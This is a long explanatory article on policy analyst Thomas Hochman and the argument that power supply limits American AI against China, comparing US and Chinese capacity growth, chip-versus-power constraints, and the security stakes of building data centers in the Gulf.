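# Thomas Hochman on AI data center power and US competition with China

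## Who Thomas Hochman is and what the argument says

Thomas Hochman is an American policy analyst who works on energy infrastructure and permitting, meaning the environmental reviews and approvals a project needs before construction or operation. Until July 2026 he led the energy and infrastructure programme at the Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), a think tank in Washington. People at FAI, like many in Congress and the AI industry, argue that American leadership in artificial intelligence depends on how quickly the United States can add electricity, and that China adds it much faster. Hochman himself has worked mostly on the laws that slow construction, while colleagues such as Samuel Hammond, FAI's chief economist, and Emmet Penney, who succeeded him, have drawn the comparison with China.

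### Career and outlets

The Foundation for American Innovation (FAI) describes itself as an organisation of technologists and policy entrepreneurs. Its staff work on energy, AI, national security and how government runs. In a letter to supporters at the end of 2025, FAI said it was becoming the centre-right's main vehicle for shaping America's "techno-industrial future" (Foundation for American Innovation, 2025).

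Hochman has a degree in statistics from the University of Vermont, according to *Thomas Hochman*, his staff profile at the Foundation for American Innovation (FAI). His early work was on permitting in general, and in November 2023 the journal *American Affairs* published his essay "It's Not Just NEPA". NEPA, the National Environmental Policy Act, requires federal agencies to study a project's environmental effects before approving it. As the essay's title indicates, Hochman thinks other laws need reform too. In American Moment's podcast episode *Why We Can't Build Anything*, he and two other guests discussed how NEPA harms American industry, innovation and national security. In April 2024, when he was a research associate at FAI, he discussed nuclear power, climate change and regulation on American Compass' *The Future of American Energy with Thomas Hochman*. In *Will Anyone Vote for Abundance?*,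 he doubted that either liberals or conservatives really want a country that builds more.

Much of Hochman's newsletter, Green Tape, concerns bargaining in Congress. In *Charting Out the New Grand Bargain for Permitting Reform*, for example, he turned to the negotiations over infrastructure bills while most energy specialists were fighting over tax credits. He and his FAI colleague Pavan Venkatakrishnan also interviewed officials and reporters about the same negotiations in an eight-episode podcast, *Right of Way* (Hochman and Venkatakrishnan, 2025). He also built a public database, the *NEPA EIS Dashboard*, which tracks how long agencies take over environmental impact statements, the most thorough kind of NEPA review, from the first public notice to the final decision.

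This work gradually began to include power for AI around 2025. That autumn, Green Tape covered the federal Loan Programs Office, which lends to energy projects, and Three Mile Island, the Pennsylvania nuclear plant whose owner had agreed to restart a reactor and sell the electricity to Microsoft. Hochman's programme moved towards AI more than he did, and the Foundation for American Innovation credited its main work on data center power in those months to other people. Daniel King wrote on how states could let data centers draw on power plants built beside them, and the engineer Anton Troynikov wrote a report on unlocking grid electricity for AI. The work it credited to Hochman covered NEPA, federal loans and greenhouse gas reporting, and included an interview on permitting barriers to powering manufacturing.

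On July 8, 2026, the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, announced that Hochman would become a non-resident senior fellow and Emmet Penney would become director (*Emmet Penney to Lead FAI's Energy & Infrastructure Program*, 2026). Biographies of Hochman still circulate with his old title.

### Why AI needs data centers, and why these need so much power

An AI model is a very large set of numbers. Producing those numbers (training) and using them to answer requests both take an enormous amount of arithmetic. Specialised chips do this arithmetic, and the computing power they supply is called compute. During training, thousands of chips work on the same model and constantly exchange results, so companies pack them close together in data centers. Each chip draws electricity while it runs and turns it into heat, and the cooling equipment draws more. The chips are also expensive and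 age fast, so owners have a strong reason to run them day and night.

The Institute for Progress, another Washington think tank, puts the demand of a single planned training cluster at up to 5 gigawatts (GW), the output of several nuclear power plants. A gigawatt is a measure of capacity: the most power that a plant can deliver, or in this case that a customer can draw, at one moment. Generation is the electricity produced over a period, which analysts of national grids count in terawatt-hours (TWh). The two are linked by the capacity factor, a plant's actual output over a year as a share of what it would produce at full power throughout:

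generation in a year (TWh) = capacity (GW) × 8.76 × capacity factor

A 5 GW cluster running at full power all year therefore uses 5 × 8.76 = 43.8 TWh. Nuclear plants with a capacity factor of 90 per cent could supply that from about 5.6 GW of capacity. Solar farms with a capacity factor of 25 per cent would need 20 GW, and they would still produce nothing at night. So data center developers ask for firm power, which is electricity available at any hour in any weather, or for batteries and backup plants to cover the gaps. Comparing countries by capacity alone can also mislead, because a gigawatt of one kind of plant may yield over three times the electricity of a gigawatt of another.

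A data center can't use power from the grid until it is connected. Interconnection is the process through which a power plant or large customer gets the permission and equipment to join the grid. The applicant files a request, engineers study whether the existing lines and transformers can carry the extra load, someone pays for any upgrades needed, and crews build them. A new data center supplied by a new power plant may have to wait for both to complete this process.

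The argument relies heavily on the idea of a binding constraint, which is economists' term for the input in shortest supply. Adding more of that input raises output, while adding more of any other does not. If a company has enough chips to draw 1.5 GW but a grid connection of only 1 GW, buying more chips would add nothing, but another half gigawatt of power would raise its usable compute by 50 per cent. If it instead had 1.5 GW of power and only enough chips to draw 1 GW, new power stations would not increase its compute. Whether electricity limits American AI therefore depends on how much power and how many chips are available at a given date, and the answer can change when chip deliveries speed up or a power plant opens.

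### The argument as a chain of five claims

The people who make the case seldom set it out in full. Put together from their separate statements, it runs as follows:

1. Leadership in AI requires a great deal of compute.
2. More compute requires new electricity, and requires it quickly.
3. China adds electricity faster than the United States does.
4. Companies that cannot get power in the United States will build their data centers abroad, or will not build them.
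5. Most of the American delay comes from law and procedure, which Congress and federal agencies can change.

Anyone who accepts all five has a reason to treat permitting reform, which used to be about making bridges and pipelines cheaper, as a matter of national power.

People usually take the first claim as a premise. In February 2026, Brian Babin, who chairs the House science committee, opened a hearing on federal permits for data centers by telling members that winning the AI race means building data centers, grids and transmission networks as well as training models. Without them, he warned, the country would fall behind China in AI research and economic growth. His warning assumes that compute decides the contest. Someone who thinks that better algorithms, skilled researchers or wide adoption matter more will reject the argument at this step.

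The second claim depends on speed as much as volume, since a shortage arises only if data centers arrive faster than new plants and lines can serve them. FAI and its allies assert that this is happening. IPAA's *Permitting Reform Coalition Letter with the Foundation for American Innovation*, addressed to congressional leaders, cites surging demand from AI, manufacturing and industrial growth and asks for "unprecedented levels" of new energy production, transmission and pipelines. IPAA is a trade association of American oil and gas producers, which have their own reasons to want pipelines. The letter's case for building does not rest on AI alone.

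The popular evidence for the third claim is often a traveller's report. Ma, the founder of the media company Tech Buzz China, toured the Chinese AI industry in 2025 and told Fortune (2025) that people there regard power for data centers as a "solved problem". She added that she is not an energy expert and got this impression from meetings and insiders. Hammond, at FAI, made the comparison in an April 2025 interview. TBPN Digest's *Foundation for American Innovation economist Samuel Hammond* (2025), a summary of the interview, credits him with the view that China's much larger additions of capacity create a longer-run bottleneck for the United States. Penney argued in *Advancing Nuclear Energy with the Loan Programs Office* that talk of a race for computing obscures the real race, which is for "thermodynamic supremacy".

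China's speed shows that a large economy can add electricity quickly, and it makes an American shortage more harmful because a rival stands to gain. However, it doesn't show that American data centers are short of power, which requires evidence for the second claim. A shortage would hurt American AI even if China built nothing, but if the data centers had all the power they could use, American AI would lose nothing even if China built ten times as fast.

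The fourth claim combines two outcomes that would affect the United States quite differently. A cluster in the Persian Gulf would still add to the compute an American company controls, though at some risk, while a cluster that is never built would add none. The Institute for Progress emphasizes the risk of building abroad, pointing to Middle Eastern governments that offer cheap power and sovereign wealth. So far the claim is largely a forecast. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) reports that almost three-quarters of the world's advanced AI computing clusters were in the United States in May 2025, and that American projects move faster than those in most other countries. Its researchers call the lead fragile, however, and cite grid capacity and permitting rules among the reasons.

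### Is the delay mainly a legal one?

The remedy depends on the fifth claim, which again uses the idea of a binding constraint. Suppose a gas plant needs three years for permits, four years for turbine delivery and two years for interconnection. These figures are invented, but the reasoning applies generally. If all three steps run at the same time, the wait is four years, and abolishing the permits would not shorten it. If the developer won't risk ordering turbines before getting the permits, the wait is at least seven years, and abolishing the permits would shorten it by three. So a reformer has to show both that reviews are long and that they hold up the other steps.

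In FAI's coalition letter, the signatories blame procedure, describing NEPA and similar laws as well-meant statutes that have turned into "procedural gauntlets". The AI company Anthropic has made a similar case in its proposals to the government. It wants one broad NEPA review to cover data centers' environmental effects, exemptions from review for some kinds of energy project, and federal land leased for data centers so that developers avoid state and local zoning. It also wants the government to help utilities with interconnection and the Energy Department to use its powers over transmission lines. These last two requests are also legal remedies in a loose sense, but the delay they address is partly due to engineering and equipment.

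Hochman's colleagues diagnose the problem in different ways. For nuclear power, Penney blames weak supply chains, which raise the cost of financing because each new project has to establish its suppliers from scratch. He proposes federal lending as the remedy. Hammond, according to TBPN Digest, proposed spending $600 billion of tariff revenue on 200 small reactors. If they are right, much of the delay comes from a shortage of money and industrial capacity, and a developer with every permit would still have to wait. That would limit how much permitting reform could achieve alone, at least for reactors, but it doesn't refute the legal diagnosis.

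### What Hochman himself has said

The earliest dated text linking Hochman to the general thesis appears to be the Foundation for American Innovation's *Letter of Support for LPO* (2025), a coalition letter dated April 14. The signatories asked the Energy Secretary to protect the budget and staff of the Loan Programs Office. They warned that cuts could slow projects such as new nuclear energy "for powering AI data centers" and so weaken "American competitiveness". This is the second claim, with a hint of the first. Hochman signed alongside companies, trade groups and other think tanks, so the wording is not his alone. The letter mentions China once, in a passage about a Nevada lithium mine that would reduce American dependence on Chinese supplies, and does not compare the two countries' grids. It also requests federal finance, which suggests that Hochman does not think permits are the only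 obstacle.

His Washington Post op-ed on nuclear power from the same season, *House Republicans Are About to Wreck Trump's Nuclear-Powered Dream*, endorses President Trump's goal of quadrupling the country's nuclear capacity but warns that cuts to energy loans and tax credits in a House bill would set back American energy security. A commentary from the Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), *How to Unleash American Energy Dominance Financing* (December 19, 2025), comes closer to the full argument. It warned that adversaries "led by China" were outpacing the United States in energy research and infrastructure. FAI published it without a named author, so it would be a mistake to credit it to Hochman.

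In 2026 Hochman's recorded work returned to permitting. The Foundation for American Innovation (2026) credits him and Venkatakrishnan with contributing to the FREEDOM Act, a bipartisan Senate bill that would let developers sue over unreasonable delay and would limit the government's power to revoke permits. Speaking as director of the programme, Hochman told Heatmap, a climate news outlet, that Senate Democrats expected "protections against permitting abuses" in any deal and that the bill was meant to provide them. The remark arose from a dispute over offshore wind farms. In these comments, which are among his latest public ones on energy policy, he discussed the terms of a deal in Congress and did not appeal to AI or China.

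Hochman doesn't use the phrase "binding constraint" in the 2025 letter or in his comment to Heatmap. Fortune's account of the American grid and the digest of Hammond's interview both use "bottleneck" instead. Hochman may well have called electricity the binding constraint in Green Tape, in testimony or on X, but these texts don't show that he did.

Of the five claims, he argues at length for the fifth. His work on NEPA, the dashboard and the FREEDOM Act all relates to it. He has given the second some support by advocating nuclear power and federal loans. He seems to take the first as given, and the comparison with China and the warning about data centers going abroad come from other people. His case for permitting reform predates the boom in data center construction and applies to factories and transmission lines as much as to AI, so it could hold even if any of the first four claims were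 wrong, but even a complete table of slow environmental reviews would not be evidence that China is winning.

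## How US and Chinese electricity growth compare, and whether power limits AI

Hochman appears to have published no comparison of his own between the Chinese and American grids. The figures used at the Foundation for American Innovation (FAI) come from Hammond. In a March 2025 comment to the federal government, which FAI published, he wrote that China had added a record 429 GW in 2024, while American electricity generation had been "essentially stagnant since 2008". A month later, according to TBPN Digest, he told an interviewer that China had added 446 GW and the United States had added nothing on net. TBPN Digest's summary is machine-written, so the higher number may be the software's mistake rather than Hammond's.

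### Checking Hammond's figures

The Chinese number is about right. Delaware Valley Journal, citing the energy analyst Caroline Wang, also gives 429 GW for 2024, so 446 is about 4 per cent too high. Both numbers measure capacity, though Hammond's comment calls it "energy generation". The comment also describes the 429 GW as a 21 per cent increase, but it increased China's total capacity by only about 15 per cent. Xinhua's *Solar leads growth in China's power generation capacity* (2026) gives a total of 3.89 terawatts (TW, each 1,000 GW) at the end of 2025, 16.1 per cent more than a year earlier, which implies about 3.35 TW at the end of 2024. Perhaps Hammond meant that additions were 21 per cent larger than in 2023.

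Hochman's US figure is wrong if it refers to capacity. Developers added 48.6 GW in 2024, according to Utility Dive (2025), which cited the Energy Information Administration (EIA), the US government's energy statistics office. Owners retired 7.5 GW, according to EIA's *Planned retirements of U.S. coal-fired electric-generating capacity to increase in 2025* (2025), so the net gain was 41.1 GW.

Zero is easier to defend as a figure for firm power, and Hammond did say that renewables had displaced coal rather than adding to the total. *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), adjusts American capacity for what each kind of plant is likely to deliver when demand peaks. It uses ratings from PJM, the country's largest grid operator: 95 per cent for nuclear, 84 for coal, 78 for gas, 34 for onshore wind and 13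 for solar. On those ratings, the 30 GW of solar from 2024 counts for about 4 GW and the 5 GW of wind for less than 2 GW. The retired plants, if they burned coal or gas, had counted for about 6 GW, so these gains and losses roughly cancel. New batteries and gas plants still leave a gain, but it is much smaller than 41 GW. CSIS finds that effective capacity has been flat since 2010, although nominal capacity rose by 172 GW.

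China's addition of 429 GW was 8.8 times everything American developers built and 10.4 times the American addition after subtracting retirements. Delaware Valley Journal's "10 times", based on numbers from the American Public Power Association, is close to the net ratio. Others say six times, which neither method gives. That figure may come from a mismatch of years. In mid-2025, EIA (2025) counted 64 GW of American additions planned for 2025, and 429 divided by 64 is 6.7. Energy Connects' *China Ramps Up Energy Boom Flagged by Musk as Key to AI* (2026) reports a similar multiple in a forecast by the research firm BloombergNEF, which expects China to add more than 3.4 TW over five years, almost six times as much as the United States.

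### The figures for 2025 and 2026

China added 543 GW of power capacity in 2025, Energy Connects reports from official data. PVTIME's *315GW+119GW* (2026) reports that 434 GW of that was solar and wind. American developers added 53 GW, their most since 2002, according to EIA's *New U.S. electric generating capacity expected to reach a record high* (2026). That includes 15 GW of batteries, which store electricity but don't generate it. EIA's *Retirement delays of U.S. electric generating capacity may continue in 2026* (2026) reports that owners had planned to retire 12.3 GW of old plants but retired only 4.6 GW, after the Energy Department ordered several coal plants to stay open.

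American developers planned to add a record 86 GW of generating capacity in 2026, while China's capacity growth slowed. Chinese capacity reached 4.16 TW at the end of October, according to official data reported by the Chinese business outlet Yicai in *国家能源局：截至10月底全国累计发电装机容量41.6亿千瓦，同比增长10.9%* (2026). That implies an increase of about 410 GW in twelve months, which is large but well below the pace of 2025.

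Capacity figures exaggerate the gap because much of what China builds is solar. China consumed 10,368 TWh in 2025, about 490 TWh or 5 per cent more than in 2024, according to S&P Global's *China's 2025 power consumption tops 10 trillion kWh for first time* (2026). American consumption was 4,195 TWh, according to EIA figures in TechNews' *EIA：美國 2026、2027 年用電量續創新高，商業用電首超住宅* (2026). EIA expects it to grow by 2.2 per cent, or about 92 TWh, in 2026, according to Enerdata's *US electricity consumption is expected to rise by 2%/year in 2026* (2026). China's 2025 increase was therefore about five times the expected US increase for 2026, rather than the ten times that capacity figures suggest.

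| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity added in 2024 | 48.6 GW (41.1 GW net of retirements) | 429 GW |
| Capacity added in 2025 | 53 GW (48.4 GW net) | 543 GW |
| Capacity in 2026 | 86 GW planned (about 75 GW net) | up about 410 GW in the year to October |
| Consumption in 2025 | 4,195 TWh | 10,368 TWh |
| Growth of generation in 2026 | 2.7 per cent (forecast) | 1.8 per cent (large producers, January to October) |

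EIA forecast in November that American generation would rise to almost 4,390 TWh in 2026, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Power Generation Growth Set to Slow in 2027* (2026). American generation is growing again after a long flat period, though EIA expects it to grow by only 1.2 per cent in 2027. The Chinese figure in the last row covers only large producers, so it misses much rooftop solar and understates growth. By the same measure, Chinese output rose only 2.2 per cent in 2025, according to the National Bureau of Statistics (2026), while consumption rose 5 per cent.

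### What China's new capacity yields

To see how much electricity 429 GW produces, one needs capacity factors. Wind and solar made up 83 per cent of the 2024 additions, or 356 GW. Xinhua's *China's newly installed wind, solar power capacity up 22 pct in 2025* (2026) reports that wind and solar supplied 22 per cent of China's electricity in 2025, and that their capacity reached 1,840 GW after growing by about 430 GW. The average over the year was therefore about 1,625 GW. With national consumption standing in for output:

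capacity factor = (0.22 × 10,368 TWh) ÷ (1,625 GW × 8.76) ≈ 16 per cent

At that rate, the 356 GW yields 57 GW on average. The additions also included 54 GW of coal and gas, which would average 23 GW at 42 per cent, the capacity factor CSIS gives for American coal plants in 2023. The remaining 19 GW, presumably mostly hydro and nuclear, adds about 6 GW at 33 per cent, the average for all Chinese plants in the first ten months of 2026. Total average output is about 86 GW, a fifth of the headline figure.

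CSIS quotes a Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory estimate that American data centers of every kind used 176 TWh in 2023, an average of 20 GW. The power plants China builds in one year supply over four times as much. However, Chinese homes, offices and factories use most of the new supply, and the solar plants generate nothing at night.

Some of China's new generating capacity is surplus. The new wind and solar plants alone yield about 500 TWh a year, roughly the whole increase in Chinese consumption in 2025, so older plants run less. According to Yicai, the average Chinese plant ran for 2,406 hours between January and October 2026, 214 fewer than a year before. David Fishman, an expert on Chinese electricity, told Fortune that the national reserve margin, meaning capacity beyond what peak demand requires, has never fallen below 80 to 100 per cent. American regional grids usually keep about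 15 per cent. Fishman's figure overstates the surplus if it counts solar farms at full power, but Goldman Sachs also expects a large one. It predicts about 400 GW of spare Chinese capacity by 2030, three times the data center demand it expects worldwide, according to *China Is Winning the Electricity Race So Far*, a National Association of Manufacturers digest of Wall Street Journal reporting.

### Chips or power: which runs out first?

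A surplus of electricity helps AI only where chips are waiting for it. A short formula makes the condition exact:

chips running = the smaller of (chips owned) and (power available ÷ power per chip)

Suppose a company has 1 GW of power and each chip needs 2 kilowatts, an illustrative figure that includes cooling, networking and other equipment. *AI energy use*, a collection of work by the research group Epoch AI, puts the chips' own share of the power at about 40 per cent. The company can run 500,000 chips. If it owns only 300,000, it leaves 0.4 GW unused. Power becomes the binding constraint when it owns more than 500,000; with 700,000, for example, it has to leave 200,000 switched off.

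China seems to be limited more by chips than by power. American export controls restrict sales of advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and its own chips are less efficient. According to a Chinese analysis translated by ruima (2025), the United States lacks power, while China struggles to turn power into compute. Hammond made a similar point in the interview, citing the head of the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, who had called hardware the biggest bottleneck.

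The size of China's own projects supports this view. In *China or US, who has the ticket to the finals*, written for the state-run Global Times, Li (2026) describes the Sugon 8000 in Zhengzhou as China's first fully homegrown cluster of 100,000 AI cards. It could meet 5 to 10 per cent of the country's demand for AI output. At 2 kilowatts a card, the cluster would need 0.2 GW, and the 86 GW from the 2024 additions would run 43 million cards. Electricity is not what keeps China from building more such clusters, although a particular site could lack a suitable connection.

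### How cheap power helps weaker chips

Plentiful electricity also helps China when low prices offset the extra power that less efficient chips use. Suppose an American data center uses 1 kilowatt-hour on a task and pays 8 cents for it. A Chinese data center with chips half as efficient needs 2 kilowatt-hours, but at 4 cents each the electricity bill is the same. These prices are invented, but NAM's digest says that some Chinese data centers pay half the American rate. A local government that discounts power only for data centers with Chinese chips would offset the chips' higher electricity use and also create customers for the chipmakers. Lin Boqiang, who heads an energy policy institute at Xiamen University, told China Daily (2026), a state newspaper, that China's energy expansion is meant to offset the export controls.

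The Chinese government also encourages companies to build data centers in the thinly populated west, close to cheap power from large wind and solar farms. Four central agencies launched this programme, usually translated as "Eastern Data, Western Compute", in 2022. rokosbas explains it well in *The Real AI Bottleneck*, but the newsletter is wrong that the United States added "next to nothing" in the same period, since it added over 50 GW in 2025 alone. In May 2026 a project at Zhongwei, in the western region of Ningxia, began to supply data centers directly from 500 megawatts of solar panels, according to a caption in *US-China AI war boils down to a contest over electricity* (Xie, 2026). At a 16 per cent capacity factor, the panels would average 80 megawatts, enough for 40,000 chips at 2 kilowatts each. The data centers would need another source after dark, and the developers plan to add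 1.5 GW of wind.

Xie, an economist, goes further and argues that AI models are becoming interchangeable, so competition comes down to the price of the service and therefore to electricity. This gives electricity too much weight. Cheap power lowers the cost of running chips but doesn't increase their supply. If a Chinese chip does half as much work per hour as an American one, matching an American cluster takes twice as many chips. Cheap power can therefore make up for poor efficiency only to the extent that factories can produce the extra chips.

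### Hammond's leap-frog claim

In *Reacting to the AI Action Plan*, the Foundation for American Innovation's July 2025 response to the Trump administration's AI strategy, Hammond wrote that because China faces weaker energy bottlenecks, the United States is "vulnerable to being leap-frogged should they catch up on AI hardware". The post also credits Hochman with many of the plan's ideas on permitting and federal land.

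An example with invented numbers shows how China could leapfrog the United States. In it, the United States has 10 million chips and 16 GW to run them, while China has 2 million chips and 40 GW. If each chip needs 2 kilowatts, the United States can run 8 million chips and China can run all 2 million of its own. If both countries then had 15 million equally good chips, China could run all of them without building any new power plants, while the United States could still run only 8 million because it would have no power for the rest.

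In a March 2025 comment, Hammond said that chip controls had limited China's AI capacity, and that without them China might already have taken the lead. If so, the controls currently keep China's electricity from helping its AI much, and loosening them would help more than another 400 GW. Sugon 8000 suggests that China is getting closer to meeting the hardware condition, but one domestic cluster is far from enough to catch up. In early 2025 China had 15 per cent of the world's AI supercomputer performance, about a fifth of the American share, according to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025).

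The claim also assumes that the American power supply would stay flat while the number of chips grows. People who study data centers disagree mainly about whether supply would stay flat.

### Does power limit American AI now?

CSIS calls electricity the "most acutely binding constraint" on American computing capacity and treats access to advanced chips as a secondary concern. It says the largest cloud companies can't get enough power for the chips they already own. In Northern Virginia, the world's largest data center market, new sites wait up to seven years for power. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said in late 2025 that it had become more accurate to describe the company as short of power than short of chips, according to ruima's translation.

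More recent evidence supports the same conclusion. Liu (2026), in *美国人工智能建设遭遇电力瓶颈*, a report for the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, quotes a Morgan Stanley forecast that American data centers will need 97 GW by 2028 and that supply will fall 70 GW short. Gas plants, fuel cells and nuclear projects at the data centers would cut the shortfall to 33 GW. Liu also reports that Anthropic listed access to power as a business risk in its IPO prospectus. Xinhua has an interest in portraying America as weak, but these assessments come from American companies. The forecast may still overstate the shortfall because it compares supply with what developers intend to build, and many of those projects will not be built whatever happens to the grid. Liu's figures include 276 GW of planned data centers, compared with 49 GW in operation.

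In December 2025 Anson Ho and three colleagues at Epoch AI argued that power is less of a bottleneck than people think. One reason to believe them is that AI companies can afford to pay high prices for electricity. Nvidia's CEO, Jensen Huang, estimates that a 1 GW data center loses about $10 billion in revenue for each quarter it is delayed, Liu reports. Running at full power for a quarter, that data center would use about 2.2 TWh, which at an illustrative 10 cents per kilowatt-hour costs $220 million. Even if Huang, who sells the chips, exaggerates several times over, an owner would pay triple for electricity that came three months sooner. This is why xAI rented mobile gas generators in Memphis, as CSIS describes, and later installed converted aircraft engines in Mississippi, measures that ordinary factories could not afford.

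Data center construction has also continued. Epoch AI finds that the power capacity of the largest AI data center has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, which would be hard to explain if power set a rigid limit. This growth may not last. In August 2025, Epoch AI warned that training runs at the upper end of its 2030 forecast might need more power than anyone can supply. Stargate, the data center project led by OpenAI and SoftBank, will be a good test. It had 0.3 GW in operation in April 2026, and Epoch AI projected more than 9 GW by 2029.

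Part of the disagreement is about what "power" means. Works in Progress' *Why American data centers can't plug in* (2026) argues that America has enough electricity but has trouble getting it to data centers. CSIS says the national grid has effectively no spare capacity. Both can be right, because CSIS is counting the plants available at peak demand, and many of those plants are partly idle the rest of the year. A data center that could switch to batteries or its own generators when demand peaks would need much less new capacity from the grid. In that case, the capacity China adds each year is a poor guide to what American AI lacks, which is often a grid connection at a particular site.

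This evidence suggests that power already delays many American projects and raises their cost, but does not yet cap the country's total AI computing. That supports the second claim in the argument for faster building, but in a weaker form than CSIS gives it. A delay of a year or two could still matter a great deal in a close contest.

A firm limit on power would not limit AI progress to the same degree, because better algorithms get more out of the same chips. CSIS expects more sudden jumps in efficiency like DeepSeek's, but also expects demand for computing to keep growing. Researchers need chips and electricity to test new algorithms, so a power shortage would also slow the development of better algorithms, though less directly than it would slow the construction of a larger cluster.

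## Where computing is built and why that is called a security question

A company with chips on order loses money while it waits for electricity, so a long wait at home can make a site abroad more attractive. The Congressional Research Service's *Data Center Energy Infrastructure* (2025) says only that if supply falls short, the United States may get fewer data centers than it wants, and developers "could potentially locate new projects in other countries". CSIS's *If Compute is the New Oil* argues that permitting and grid limits already increase the pressure to build abroad.

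Training is the easiest AI work to relocate because it can happen wherever there is power, while data centers that answer users' requests work better near those users. The Institute for Progress therefore expects companies to train where energy is readily available, and argues that the country with the best training sites will have outsized influence over AI.

Hochman appears to have made no public statement on whether a power shortage drives data centers abroad, though there may be one in Green Tape. In July 2025 his profile at the Foundation for American Innovation (2025) listed four pieces, and none of the titles is about where companies build. His Washington Post op-ed comes closest because it treats nuclear power as a matter of energy security, but a country can have secure electricity and still lose data centers to its neighbors.

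### Would companies leave?

*The Compute Coalition*, a Carnegie Endowment study (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), reports that almost three-quarters of advanced AI clusters were in the United States as of May 2025. It also models a 100-megawatt AI data center in ten countries over a twelve-year life. In the United States, a one-year delay costs about $550 million of the project's roughly $10 billion value, while doubling the price of electricity costs $441 million.

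A typical large project takes 24 months from approval to running chips in the United States and 22 in the United Arab Emirates (UAE), compared with 34 in Britain and 42 in Germany. The UAE ranks first, and a project there is worth 3.5 per cent more than an American one. Finishing two months sooner accounts for only about 1 percentage point of that, so most of the advantage presumably comes from taxes and other costs.

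If American projects took a year longer, the United States would fall from second place in the ranking to fifth, behind the UAE, Finland, Canada and India. Three of those four are democracies, and the model doesn't include China.

The American figure may make the United States look better than it is, because it mostly reflects places that welcome data centers, such as Texas, and leaves out the planning and land permits that come before construction. However, a developer who can't get power in Virginia can go to Texas, where OpenAI's Stargate project in Abilene got its first permit for on-site gas turbines within two weeks of applying. Generating power on site can allow a data center to open a year or more sooner. The Congressional Research Service lists several such projects, including 4.5 GW of gas turbines at Homer City in Pennsylvania, and concludes that the industry has so far obtained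 enough electricity.

These alternatives could become more limited. Legislators in Virginia, Georgia and Oklahoma have proposed bills to block new data centers, and Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) reports that some counties already have moratoriums. More generating capacity would not lift these moratoriums, though it might ease the worries about electricity prices behind some of them.

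### The Gulf projects

In May 2025 President Trump announced agreements to build large AI data centers in the UAE and Saudi Arabia. An administration official told The New York Times that the deal with G42, an Abu Dhabi company, could put the most powerful training site of 2029 in the UAE rather than the United States. Marginal Revolution's *The most important decision of the Trump administration?* (2025) quotes the remark and blames local opponents of construction in the United States.

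The first projects are much smaller than that forecast suggests. The Power Allocation, a podcast, puts the first phase of Stargate UAE, a planned 1-gigawatt cluster, at 200 megawatts and a project by the Saudi company Humain at 250 megawatts. The podcast reports that the 200 megawatts are already online, but Latitude Media's *Trump called renewables a security threat*, from April 2026, describes the Gulf build-out as still under construction. Even if the 200 megawatts are online, Amazon and Anthropic brought more than twice that amount online at a single site in Indiana within eighteen months.

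War has since made the region riskier. On March 1, 2026, Iranian drones damaged three Amazon Web Services data centers, two in the UAE and one in Bahrain. Phillips-Robins and colleagues cite an estimate that the price of $100 million of war insurance in the Gulf rose nineteenfold, to $5 million. In their model, returns in the UAE would be 1.7 per cent below American returns if the conflict delayed projects there by six months, and 7.8 per cent below after a year's delay with higher building and insurance costs. Alexander (2026) is more optimistic about the region in *Gulf States Retain Advantages in the AI Race Despite War*.

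The Gulf also has limited electricity. Its countries generated just over 800 TWh in 2023, less than a fifth of the American total. Epoch AI expects AI data centers worldwide to draw more than 100 GW by 2030, and drawing 100 GW all year would use 876 TWh. The Gulf could host several very large American clusters, but it could not host most of the build-out without hugely expanding its grids.

Access to investment is another reason, besides power, to build data centers in the Gulf. Gulf governments have sovereign wealth to invest, and several AI developers depend on private capital. Transformer describes G42 building data centers as part of a $1.5 billion investment deal with Microsoft. A new American data center in Abu Dhabi is therefore weak evidence that the company couldn't get power in the United States.

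### Why the host country matters

Where a data center is built could affect legal control, the risk of theft, access in a crisis, the domestic economy and influence over foreign users. The risks differ greatly between an ally, a Gulf state and China. For American companies, building in China is mostly hypothetical because of export controls and the danger of putting a leading model within Beijing's reach.

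A host government has legal control over data centers on its territory. It can tax or inspect them, insist on a local partner, or compel the operator to hand over data. American ownership limits this power but doesn't remove it. In an allied democracy, a company can usually contest an order in court, although local privacy rules may still conflict with what the US government wants. In the UAE, officials can tell state-owned utilities to put AI projects first. This speeds up construction, but the same officials could also put pressure on an operator who displeased them. In China, a company would have little chance of refusing a demand from the state.

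Theft is harder to undo. Anyone who copies a trained model's numbers, known as its weights, gets the model without paying to train it. The Institute for Progress argues that thieves are less likely to try this in the United States, and less likely to succeed, because American intelligence agencies have more resources and can respond to attacks. Close allies can offer some of the same protection. In the Gulf, the main fear is a leak to China. The Cipher Brief reports that national security hawks in both American parties worry about "backdoor" access to advanced chips and data. Building in China would put the weights in the country American officials most want to keep them from.

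Building data centers in the United States is not enough to prevent theft, though. The Institute for Progress also says that American developers underinvest in security at home because each fears falling behind if it spends the time and money. Training models at home and serving customers from abroad would not be enough either, since every data center that runs a model needs a copy of its weights.

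In a crisis, the owner of a foreign data center could lose it to an attack or to a decision by the host government. The March strikes damaged buildings, cut power and set off fire suppression systems that caused water damage. Brookings points out that no agreement with a host government can guarantee the machines' physical safety. Some allied sites are also exposed to attack, since Finland borders Russia and South Korea borders North Korea, but an allied government is less likely to cut off an American company. In a conflict with China, an American operator would have to assume that any site in China was lost.

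Compute also gives its host influence over people who depend on it. Phillips-Robins and colleagues compare this with OPEC's position in oil, arguing that even a single-digit share of the world's compute could do real harm if its host could credibly take it offline. When data centers are in the United States, Washington can restrict foreign users' access in a dispute. If American companies come to rely on clusters in the Gulf, governments there gain similar power over the United States, and moving the clusters would be slow and expensive. An ally hosting them would gain the same power but have more to lose by using it. Beijing would gain this influence over other countries that Chinese data centers serve.

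The economic reason for building data centers at home has less to do with security. Construction wages, permanent jobs and taxes go largely to the host country, whether that is Canada, Saudi Arabia or China. But about 80 per cent of the capital cost is computing equipment, which costs much the same everywhere and which the host mostly imports. Only about 20 per cent goes on buildings, electrical systems, cooling and other work. The lost taxes could matter more than the lost jobs if AI shifts income from workers to companies, as Phillips-Robins and colleagues suggest it may.

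### Does an American shortage help China?

A data center project that leaves Virginia doesn't move to China, and its chips don't go there unless the US government allows the sale. China is short of chips rather than power, and an American power shortage doesn't increase its chip production. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that China produced only 1 to 4 per cent as many AI chips as the United States in 2025.

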